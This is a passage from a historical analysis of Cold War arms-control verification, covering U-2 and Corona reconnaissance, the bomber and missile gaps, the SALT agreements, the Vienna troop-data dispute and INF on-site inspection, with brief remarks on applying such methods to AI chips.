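By then the CIA had nearly finished testing the U-2, an unarmed aircraft that could fly at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft weapons. Eisenhower worried that flying it over the Soviet Union might start a war. The CIA believes he proposed Open Skies partly to avoid having to make such flights. He said at the time that he would give the proposal "one shot", and that if the Soviets refused, "we'll fly the U-2".

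The first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, photographed the Leningrad shipyards and several military airfields. The next day's flight photographed the Moscow factory that built the Bison, a new heavy bomber. CIA officials had told Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably miss the aircraft or detect it only briefly. But Soviet controllers tracked the planes well enough to send up fighters, and American analysts later found small images of the fighters in the photographs, climbing towards the U-2 and falling away again.

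On 10 July the Soviet government protested, and Eisenhower suspended the flights. He told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that if another country did this to the United States "the reaction would be drastic". He also feared that Americans would be shocked to learn that their government had violated international law.

William Frye, who knew nothing of the U-2, noticed that Soviet diplomats became more hostile to aerial inspection that summer. The U-2 flights may help explain this. But they had been fairly accommodating in February and March, just after the balloon flights, so intrusions did not always harden the diplomats' position.

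The July photographs were relevant to an argument in Washington about Soviet bombers. At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots had apparently flown the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft, and analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union might own 40, because some of any air force's planes are always under repair. They then assumed that Soviet factories were rapidly building more. American newspapers and politicians began to talk of a "bomber gap".

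By 1956 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases in July, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. According to the CIA, this ended the controversy and allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

The estimates came down more slowly. Nine empty bases did not prove that there were no Bisons elsewhere, and photographs of airfields could not show how many bombers Soviet leaders planned to build. The CIA memorandum *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put the number in service at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, the other Soviet heavy bomber. Analysts had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compared the next two annual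 estimates. The table shows how the number of heavy bombers expected in 1960 fell.

| Year of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers expected in 1960 |
|---|---|
| 1956 | about 800 |
| 1957 | 400 to 600 |
| 1958 | 100 to 200 |
| 1960 | 135 |

The last figure comes from the State Department's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The 1956 forecast was therefore about six times too high.

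American secrecy prolonged the dispute. When the CIA began lowering its Bison figures in November 1956, it could not tell most members of Congress about the U-2, and some suspected that the White House had ordered lower numbers to save money. James Killian and Edwin Land, two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, had proposed in June that if a U-2 were lost, the government should admit to the flights and say they guarded against surprise attack, but CIA officials kept the weather cover story.

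### The search for missiles

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans worried less about bombers and more about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could fly between the two countries in about half an hour. Khrushchev encouraged the worry, telling journalists in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

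The first Soviet ICBM was so large that analysts thought crews could move it only by rail, so U-2 pilots searched along railway lines. A flight in February 1960 found no missile sites. The Air Force still believed that the Soviet Union might have deployed 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any. In January, the secretary of defense, the Air Force chief of staff and Allen Dulles had each given the Senate a different number.

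Eisenhower was reluctant to approve more flights before the Paris summit in May. He said his reputation for honesty was his great asset there, and that the Soviets could ruin it by displaying a captured U-2. He still allowed one more flight, provided it took place by 1 May.

Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan that morning on the 24th deep flight into Soviet territory and the first planned to cross the whole country. Soviet radar detected his plane before it reached the border. Near Sverdlovsk, an anti-aircraft missile exploded just behind the plane at 70,500 feet. Another missile from the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter.

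Powers survived, which American officials had thought impossible. They announced a weather plane was missing, and Khrushchev waited several days before revealing that he had the pilot. In Paris he demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights would not resume but refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

Powers was supposed to continue north over Yur'ya and Plesetsk, which American analysts listed in 1961 among five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. If he had got through in clear weather, he might have brought back the evidence the flights were meant to find.

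### How Corona worked

The replacement, a photographic satellite called Corona, was almost ready. The CIA and the Air Force ran it jointly and disguised it as a series of scientific satellites called Discoverer. Its first eight reconnaissance missions returned no pictures. Engines burned too long, a satellite tumbled and a parachute tore. In April 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, a new polyester-based film got the camera working in orbit, but the recovery system failed. The ninth mission, launched on 18 August 1960, succeeded.

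McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, describes the equipment. A picture passed through four stages:

1. As the satellite moved along its orbit, the camera swept from side to side through 70 degrees and exposed a long strip of film. A mechanism compensated for the satellite's motion, which would otherwise have blurred the picture.
2. The exposed film wound into a capsule. When it was full, or the mission was over, the capsule separated from the satellite and fell back into the atmosphere.
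3. The capsule came down by parachute over the Pacific, where an aircraft caught it in mid-air. Ships and helicopters stood by in case it fell into the sea.
4. Technicians developed the film, and photo interpreters in Washington searched it under magnification.

The interpreters compared each new picture with objects they already understood. In April 1956 U-2 pilots had photographed American installations that resembled Soviet targets, so that interpreters could practise on sites whose purpose they knew. Launch pads at the Soviet missile test range looked much like deployed ones, so analysts who later studied pictures of the range could recognise pads elsewhere. An old balloon photograph of empty woodland became useful when a satellite later showed a clearing and a new road there.

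The August mission returned 3,000 feet of film covering more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights combined. This was about a fifth of the country, and about 60 per cent of the area that Soviet negotiators had offered to open in April 1957 in exchange for access to three-quarters of the United States.

The pictures were much coarser than the U-2's. Their resolution was between 25 and 40 feet, so an interpreter could easily see an airfield but could not reliably make out a lorry. By the end of the programme the best cameras could resolve about six feet, enough to pick out a car without identifying the model. From 1962 the satellites carried two cameras, one tilted forwards and the other backwards, to produce stereoscopic pictures.

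The satellites took longer to become reliable. Only five of the first 20 missions with the two earliest cameras produced usable photographs. Later satellites carried two capsules and stayed up for as long as 19 days, compared with one day in 1960. A single mission could photograph about 18 million square miles in stereo.

### The missile gap before and after

Soviet secrecy left American intelligence with little direct evidence for its missile estimates. In August 1960, the CIA, the armed services and the State Department agreed that they could not identify a single operational Soviet ICBM site and had no direct evidence of the rate of production. They based their forecasts partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. According to the State Department, the Air Force expected 700 launchers by mid-1963, the director of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

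Their forecasts for mid-1961 differed just as widely, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In June 1961 the official range was still 50 to 100 launchers. Later that summer, in a document published by the State Department, intelligence officials wrote that this range was probably too high and that individual estimates ran from "a few" to 125.

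The new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), appeared in September and put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Army and Navy accepted this figure, but the head of Air Force intelligence did not.

| Estimate | CIA | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in mid-1961, forecast in 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
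| Launchers in 1961, estimated that September | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 | about 50 |
| Launchers in mid-1963, forecast in 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| Launchers in mid-1963, forecast in September 1961 | 75 to 125 | 75 to 125 | about 250 |

Censors removed the passages that would identify the new evidence. Corona is the obvious candidate, since the analysts wrote that their coverage had grown substantially since mid-1960 and now included more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. Another source was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who had begun passing documents to the British and Americans that spring.

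With better evidence, the analysts lowered their ICBM estimate but confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. They had expected these launchers to be mobile but found them at fixed sites. The lower ICBM figure is more believable because the analysts didn't revise everything downwards.

President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in Nashville in 1967 that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. Before it, he said, the United States had been building things it did not need. But Soviet secrecy was not the only reason for the spending. The Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap favoured the United States.

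The change also hurt Soviet leaders. If Khrushchev was hiding weakness in 1955, as his son wrote, satellites had now exposed it. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the attacker had used. The Soviet fear of becoming a target also had some basis. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen examined in a memorandum how a small American first strike might destroy Soviet nuclear forces. Kennedy ordered no such attack, and Soviet missiles became much harder to destroy as crews moved them into underground silos.

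### Why Moscow tolerated satellites

Flying a spy plane over another country without permission was plainly illegal, because international law gives each state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. But no treaty fixed the height at which airspace ended, and a satellite cannot avoid passing over other countries.

As early as September 1954, a U.S. adviser recommended in a paper filed under the CIA's *Aerial Reconnaissance* (1954) that the first satellite be launched in a peaceful setting, such as the coming International Geophysical Year, to make later launches easier. The Soviet Union set the precedent instead. Sputnik passed over the United States and many other countries in October 1957, and no government protested. A few days later, Donald Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good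 turn by establishing the freedom of space.

The same CIA file contains an unofficial letter to Bulganin that someone working in Boston drafted for Eisenhower in December 1957. The writer proposed that Eisenhower welcome Soviet satellites as a step towards Open Skies and announce that American inspection satellites would follow. The United States would also name an air base in Alaska where Soviet inspection planes could enter whenever they liked. Nothing in the file suggests that Eisenhower sent the letter.

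One proposal was to end sovereignty at the height that ordinary military aircraft could defend, much as countries had once set their territorial waters by the range of a coastal gun. This rule would have served the United States well in 1957, when Soviet fighters could not reach a U-2. It would have worked poorly as a permanent boundary, because the limit would have risen whenever a country built a better missile.

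Soviet diplomats did not at first accept that Sputnik's flights over other countries had set a precedent for photographing them from orbit. In June 1962 they asked a United Nations committee to declare that using satellites to gather intelligence was incompatible with humanity's purposes in space. American diplomats answered that observing from orbit was as lawful as observing a coast from the high seas. By the autumn of 1963 the Soviet delegation had dropped the demand. The declaration on space that the General Assembly adopted that December did not ban reconnaissance, and neither did the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

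The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union now had its own photographic satellites. The first successful one, Zenit, flew in the spring of 1962. In 1963 Khrushchev reportedly joked to Paul-Henri Spaak, then Belgium's foreign minister, that satellites could now do the work of aerial inspection and that he might show Spaak his pictures. The timing fits only roughly, since Soviet diplomats asked for the ban a few weeks after Zenit's first success, but a ban became less attractive as the programme grew.

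Satellites were also easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate than spy planes. A radar operator who sees an unknown aircraft crossing the border has minutes to decide whether it is carrying a camera or a bomb, whereas a satellite follows a predictable orbit and has no pilot to capture. In 1962 the American government stopped discussing reconnaissance satellites in public, and no president officially confirmed that they existed until Jimmy Carter did in 1978. Soviet leaders therefore seldom had to explain to their own people why foreigners were photographing the country.

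### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

In January 1964 Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences. A freeze on characteristics would have stopped each side from replacing its missiles with better ones. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to monitor declared factories and to make a limited number of visits each year to places where they suspected undeclared factories. Soviet negotiators called this inspection without disarmament, the same objection they had made to Open Skies, and the talks produced no agreement.

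Eight years later the two countries reached a deal that involved no inspectors. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, known together as SALT I, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty restricting missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers for five years and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines.

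The negotiators had chosen things that satellites could see. A missile can be hidden in a warehouse, but a silo is a large hole in the ground with roads, fences and a concrete lid, and it takes a long time to build even when crews hurry. In 1961 American analysts assumed that Soviet crews might eventually cut the time needed to prepare a launch site to about 18 months. Even at that pace, a satellite that photographed an area only a few times a year would have had several chances to find the work in progress.

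Small counting errors also mattered less as the Soviet force grew. According to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, the Soviet Union had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers on 1 October 1972. Fifteen secret silos would have added about 1 per cent to that total, whereas in 1961 they might have doubled the force.

Coe and Vaynman read the contrast as support for their model of when states can do without access. They find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own, because inspections would have revealed too much. The comparison fits, since the 1964 proposal depended on what was happening inside factories and SALT I mostly did not.

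Yet the military balance had also changed. In an estimate published by the State Department, American analysts put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers for mid-1964. The United States had several times as many. A freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, so Soviet leaders would have had good reason to refuse one in 1964 even if satellites could have verified everything. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the American total of 1,054 launchers. Better monitoring made SALT I possible, but it probably would not have been enough without the Soviet build-up.

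SALT I also left out missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, which both countries were developing. Satellites could not count the warheads, because a silo looks the same from above whether its missile holds one or ten. In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying these missiles, with on-site inspection. Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on making and deploying them, but not on testing them, and without inspection. Neither side accepted the other's terms, and over the next decade both countries deployed thousands of the warheads.

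### National technical means

The two SALT I agreements have nearly identical rules on monitoring. Each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means of verification", used consistently with recognised principles of international law. The negotiators did not define the phrase, and neither text mentions satellites. In practice the phrase meant mainly satellites, along with radars and listening posts outside the other country's territory.

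The two governments then promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which ruled out shooting down a photographic satellite or blinding its camera. They also promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification, such as stretching camouflage netting over a new silo.

The second promise covered only concealment that made the agreements harder to verify, so a government could still hide tanks, laboratories or anything else that SALT I did not limit. It also did not require either country to change its existing construction, assembly or repair practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof, for example, could continue to do so.

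Each government complained about the other's conduct. American officials objected to an increase in Soviet concealment in 1974, though they later concluded that it had stopped growing. Soviet officials objected to large shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters protected the concrete from the weather, but eventually made them smaller. In 1975 there were reports that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, but the Defense Department traced the bright light to fires along gas pipelines.

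These promises made satellite monitoring somewhat more cooperative. The United States had begun it without asking, and Soviet forces could not have stopped it in 1960. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had tested weapons that could attack satellites, so its restraint was partly a choice. Soviet leaders had agreed not to interfere with American satellites and had gained the same protection for their own.

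### Roofs, cloud and unfinished plans

Cloud had hidden most of Moscow from the U-2 in July 1956, and it remained a nuisance for satellites, which could not delay a pass until the sky cleared. Longer missions improved the odds of a good picture. Film took days to reach an analyst, so early satellites were poor at giving warning of an attack. Anyone who knew a satellite's orbit could also move equipment indoors before it passed.

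Mobile missiles were a more serious problem, because a missile that moves between forests and garages can be counted twice or missed. American analysts in 1961 were lucky that the shorter-range Soviet missiles, which had truck-mounted equipment, turned out to use fixed sites. The Interim Agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs because the two sides could not agree on how to treat them. The United States declared on its own that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims. Negotiators later turned to inspections to deal with the problem.

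Photographs taken from above could not show what factories produced under their roofs. In 1961 analysts could identify individual launch sites for the shorter-range missiles, but could say only that each launcher "probably" had two spare missiles. If they were wrong by one missile per launcher, their total would have been off by 250 to 300. Photographs of a factory show its size, its deliveries and perhaps its lights at night, but an analyst still has to guess what leaves in closed railway wagons. Analysts who now study data centres from above also have to guess at what they cannot see.

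Satellites were least useful for judging intentions. The 1972 count of ICBM launchers included 120 of a type that could reach the United States, but their location suggested that Soviet commanders might have meant them for Europe. Predicting future forces was harder still. American analysts exaggerated future Soviet forces in the 1950s and then tended to underestimate them in the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. They had not understood how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. Their forecasts were better for the next year or so than for several years ahead, as one would expect if photographs show construction already under way.

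### How much of the asymmetry remained

Satellites removed most of the difference in what each side knew about where the other's bases were. Corona did in practice roughly what the flights did in the earlier example of 1,000 sites, and the Soviet Union received nothing in return. Its negotiators had asked for troop cuts and the closure of foreign bases in exchange for letting Americans look. Once the Americans could look without permission, the Soviets had less to offer for those concessions.

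Soviet satellites let Moscow check what it read in American publications and observe China and other countries that published much less. Soviet analysts probably learned less about the United States from these satellites than Americans learned about the Soviet Union from Corona, because the United States already published much more about itself. Equal flights under Open Skies would have had the same imbalance.

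The remaining gap in what each side could learn about the other was greatest for weapons that had not yet been built. During the 1960s the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Congress a yearly statement of how many missiles the United States intended to have over the next several years, and a version was made public. Soviet planners could read it, argue about whether to believe it and start building a response before the Americans had started construction. The Soviet government published no such plans, so American analysts usually had to wait until a satellite photographed construction under way.

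## Declared numbers and on-site inspection

By the 1970s satellites had given the United States most of the photographs that Eisenhower asked for in 1955. They could not supply the "blueprints" he had also asked for, which were lists of each side's forces and their locations. A government can photograph its rival without permission, but it needs the rival's cooperation and honesty for a data exchange, in which each side formally declares what it holds.

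### Checking a declaration

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how governments have checked one another's nuclear declarations, partly to see whether similar methods could work for AI chips. For missiles, the work falls into three stages:

1. Each government declares how many missiles it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors visit the listed sites and count. This gives a baseline.
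2. Analysts compare the list with satellite photographs and other intelligence. If a satellite has photographed a missile base that is not on the list, the government has some explaining to do.
3. Each government then reports the missiles it builds, moves or destroys, and inspectors return from time to time. The current total should equal the baseline plus production minus destruction.

Inspectors don't need to visit every site to have a good chance of finding a false declaration. Suppose a government lists 50 bases and gives a false count for five of them. Inspectors who visit ten bases at random have about a 69 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five, and with 20 visits the chance rises to about 93 per cent. These odds apply only to bases on the list, so inspectors could visit all 50 and still miss a base the government didn't declare.

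According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system concentrated on nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite these inspections. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger systems that followed, though some cheating may have gone undetected.

An error in the baseline also carries over into every later total. If a government has 660 missiles but declares 600, inspectors can watch it destroy all 600 and record each one correctly, and it will still have 60.

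### The Vienna data dispute

NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued for more than 15 years about how many troops each had in central Europe. In October 1973 they opened talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in the two German states, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Western governments wanted each alliance to reduce to about 700,000 ground troops in this area, so the starting figures would determine how many soldiers each had to withdraw.

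Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981) traces the numbers through the first seven years of the talks. In November 1973 Western delegates put the Pact's ground forces at 925,000 and NATO's at 777,000. Eastern delegates presented no figures until June 1976. The table compares their count with the Western estimate, as given in Bowman's *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (1985), and shows the withdrawals each would have required.

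| Warsaw Pact forces in the area | Western estimate | Eastern figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 962,000 | 805,000 | 157,000 |
| Air force personnel | 200,000 | 182,300 | 17,700 |
| Total | 1,162,000 | 987,300 | 174,700 |
| Ground troops to withdraw to reach 700,000 | 262,000 | 105,000 | 157,000 |

In June 1978 Eastern delegates accepted the ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, provided the West accepted their data. NATO would have had to withdraw about 91,000 troops, which means it had about 791,000. By the Eastern count, the Pact had nearly the same number, but by the Western count it had about 171,000 more than NATO. Under the Eastern data the Pact would have withdrawn 105,000 men, and if the Western estimate was right it would still have had about 857,000.

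Some of the difference probably came from the way each side counted. Western analysts counted everyone in army uniform. Eastern officials counted people who did jobs that normally belonged to ground forces, so a soldier who spent his service building roads might appear only in the Western total. Bowman, citing a congressional report, attributes about 80,000 of the missing men to Polish troops whom the Pact did not consider active combat forces. Smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops could have come from differing definitions or ordinary intelligence errors. The rest included about 50,000 Soviet soldiers, enough for more than four divisions, whom Eastern officials had not accounted for.

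The Western estimate was not very firm either. CIA (1974), a memorandum written jointly with military intelligence in support of the talks, raised the estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500. Analysts had known for years that Soviet divisions were receiving more tanks, but had assumed that only some divisions had received them. NATO governments also disagreed. In an undated cable, now in the CIA's files, officials told the American delegation to a NATO data conference to enter a formal reservation if the others voted for totals much higher than those agreed in June.

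In March 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, which showed that the largest gaps were in the Soviet and Polish figures. An update in 1980 left a difference of about 150,000. Western delegates then asked for the strength of each division. Eastern delegates replied that the West was using the dispute to find out how the Pact had organised its forces, and that nobody could promise that the extra detail would settle anything.

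Both arguments were reasonable. Western analysts could have compared a figure for each division with what they knew about that division's barracks and seen where the counts differed. They would also have learned which divisions were short of men, information useful to a general planning an attack.

Inspectors might have settled the matter, because satellite photographs of a barracks can hardly show how many men are inside. Western governments asked for 18 inspections a year. Eastern governments at first called negotiated verification an excuse for spying, but later offered some voluntary visits and permanent observation points where troops entered and left the area. The observation points would have shown changes after the withdrawals, but not how many men had been in the area to begin with.

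Both sides eventually considered starting reductions before agreeing on the baseline. Soviet negotiators suggested withdrawing 20,000 Soviet and 13,000 American troops and leaving the formal agreement for later. Bowman objected that this left the eventual size of the Eastern reductions open. According to an undated paper in the CIA's files, American officials considered postponing agreement on the data if Moscow would accept reductions that inspectors could verify. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, a January 1986 commentary, welcomed new Western proposals for gathering direct evidence on the strength of particular Soviet units, but argued that the West was asking for too many inspections. The talks were still deadlocked over troop data and verification in February 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and ended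 the next year without an agreement.

The dispute over 150,000 men may not have been the only obstacle to an agreement. It suited governments that were in no hurry to reach one. Brady writes that nobody involved in preparing the talks expected large reductions soon. The Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators who were calling for American troops to come home, and the Soviet Union attended in exchange for a separate conference on European security. Bluth, who used newly available archives, finds that Eastern governments were trying to preserve their military advantages while limiting the West German army.

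### The SALT II data base

Soviet negotiators were more forthcoming about long-range missiles and bombers. SALT I had left monitoring to satellites and not required declarations, so American officials relied on their own count of Soviet launchers. Moscow supplied official numbers for SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979. Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the agreed data base, which lists both countries' forces as of 1 November 1978.

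| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each country, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. By its own figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States only 34. In Vienna, by contrast, the Eastern figures meant the Pact would have to withdraw fewer men.

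Soviet officials gave away little by admitting this, because the United States had for years used satellites to count silos and photograph submarines and bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States neither required nor relied on the data for verification. The two governments used the numbers to make sure they applied the treaty's categories in the same way, and officials were supposed to update the numbers at each session of a joint commission. If the two sides had disagreed about whether an aircraft was a heavy bomber, the data base would have revealed the disagreement before either side accused the other of cheating.

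Satellites could not distinguish missiles with several warheads from those with one, so negotiators also agreed on how to count them. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several separately targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher of a type that had held or fired such a missile counted too. These rules may have overstated the number of multiple-warhead missiles, but observers could apply them from outside the country. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet government declared 608 ICBM launchers in this category, up from 576 the previous November.

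SALT II never came into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, although both governments said they would observe its limits. The treaty also contained an early sign of trouble with mobile missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-16 ICBM, partly because that missile seemed to share components with the shorter-range SS-20, and American officials doubted they could tell the two apart once Soviet forces had deployed them.

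### Why American officials dropped "anytime, anywhere"

The Soviet SS-20 could reach targets across Europe, and its launcher could drive away at night. The American Pershing II, which the United States began deploying in response, could reach Moscow within minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both countries to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and some shorter-range ones. Satellites alone could not verify that the countries had done so, so the treaty combined declarations with on-site inspections.

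During the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed that inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time. The same rule would have applied to the United States, so Soviet inspectors could have asked to see factories that made stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could even have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. As an agreement came closer, Coe and Vaynman write, the CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether.

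Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that inspection had begun to look like "a very expensive trade off". The more certain each side became about the other's missiles, the more it would have to reveal about things the treaty didn't cover. American officials could have worked this out in 1981. Jack Mendelson, an arms control specialist, thought the administration had been slow to see that inspectors would also come to the United States and its allies. The administration had little reason to think about this while it expected Moscow to refuse.

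By 1987 the two countries had almost swapped their 1955 positions. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, complained that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the factory gates, while his government would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these Soviet offers were bluffs, but cite internal papers showing that Soviet officials had seriously considered inspections of missile factories. In November, less than a month before the signing, the two sides were still arguing about verification, partly because the United States wanted to exclude some of its own sites.

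### The sensor at the factory gate

One Soviet factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would continue to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had identical first stages, and they left the factory in closed canisters. Unless inspectors opened some canisters, the factory could go on sending out SS-20s, but opening all of them would reveal far more about the SS-25 than Soviet officers would accept.

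In late 1983 the American defence department asked Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, how inspectors might monitor a factory's exits. Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site to test its equipment. The second stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had different dimensions, so inspectors X-rayed each canister at the factory gate and measured the second stage in the image. They could tell whether the missile was an SS-20 without opening the canister, and they learned almost nothing else about an SS-25.

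In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the sensor raised the chance of detecting a violation while barely changing what the United States could expect from a conflict, which made the slope in the earlier worked example very gentle. The sensor worked because inspectors had only one question to answer and the two missiles differed in a way a simple measurement could reveal. Even so, Soviet officials later complained that the machine was recording images a few centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

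A sensor at one gate could not detect missiles that had left before it was installed, or any that came from another factory. Under the treaty, inspectors therefore also checked the first declarations at the listed sites, watched crews destroy the missiles, and confirmed that bases had closed. They could return to sites at short notice. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations and accepted the risk.

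The risk was easier to accept because the treaty set the limit at zero. Finding a single missile would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 400, inspectors would have to show that the total exceeded 400. A few hidden SS-20s would also have made little difference to the military balance, since both countries were keeping thousands of longer-range weapons.

### Second thoughts in Moscow

The sensor helped to reassure Soviet officials, but Soviet leaders had already begun to doubt their generals' reasons for secrecy. In late summer 1986 Eduard Shevardnadze, foreign minister under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, argued with military leaders that American demands for inspection were "harmless enough". Several Soviet agencies also concluded in studies that earlier fears had been exaggerated.

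Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs, which Coe and Vaynman quote, that opposition to inspections had been mainly an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". He had won the argument and had an interest in making the generals look foolish, but Marshal Akhromeyev's remark to the Politburo about "all that shame" supports his claim.

Exposing weakness had been more dangerous for the Soviet Union in 1955, when it had few bombers. By 1978 it was declaring 950 missile launchers on submarines alone, and an inspector's report on a disorganized army division would not have helped the United States destroy the launchers.

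### The figures of 1988 and 1989

The new attitude also extended to force figures, the subject of the Vienna dispute. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, records a private discussion in Warsaw on 15 July. Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, told his allies that any figures they published on their forces had to be exact. He believed that Western intelligence knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He warned that NATO would notice and accuse the Pact of lying if it declared too little, and that inspectors would find out on site if it declared too much to hide shortages.

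NATO published its own estimates that November and challenged the Pact to reply. In January 1989 the Pact released detailed figures for the first time and said they showed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected that conclusion and found some of the numbers confusing. But he also said, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, that negotiators would now understand each side's view better.

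The tank figures show what the disagreement was about. The first and last rows below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We Say/They Say*. The middle row is a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* compared that count with NATO's.

| Who counted | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Pact lead |
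|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 51,500 | 16,424 | 35,076 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 53,000 | 22,200 | 30,800 |
| Warsaw Pact | 59,470 | 30,690 | 28,780 |

The Pact declared about 8,000 more tanks than NATO thought it had. The larger disagreement was over NATO's tanks, which the Pact put at nearly twice NATO's own figure. Secrecy can hardly explain this gap, because NATO countries published far more about their armies than Pact countries did. The two sides had different rules for counting things like tanks in storage, and a government can choose a rule that suits it without lying. The Pact's published lead of 28,780 tanks was close to the 30,000 that Yazov had given his colleagues in private, which suggests he had followed his own advice.

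### When nobody has the production records

If the Pact's figure for its own tanks was right, and both sides were counting the same things, NATO's estimate was about 13 per cent too low. Different rules for counting stored tanks probably explain part of the gap, so the true error may have been smaller. Even a smaller error would be notable, because tanks are large and Western intelligence had been watching them for decades.

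An error of that size matters because a dishonest government can use it to conceal weapons. If the Pact had declared 51,500 tanks in January 1989, it would have matched NATO's estimate while leaving out 8,000 tanks. Inspectors visiting the declared bases would have found what they expected, provided the missing tanks were somewhere else. A declaration that matches an outside estimate is therefore weak evidence unless the estimate is accurate, and it is even weaker if the analysts published their estimate first, as NATO did.

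A trusted production record would have narrowed the gap. If NATO had known how many tanks Soviet factories had built and how many had been exported or scrapped, it could have asked where the rest were. As with plutonium, inspectors can start such a record only when they arrive, but older weapons eventually wear out, and the record then covers most of those that remain.

Yazov didn't try to exploit NATO's error, apparently because he didn't know about it. He thought NATO could count his tanks to within 1,000, and that made him careful. A government that knew how little its rival could see would have less reason to declare its numbers honestly.

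## The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies

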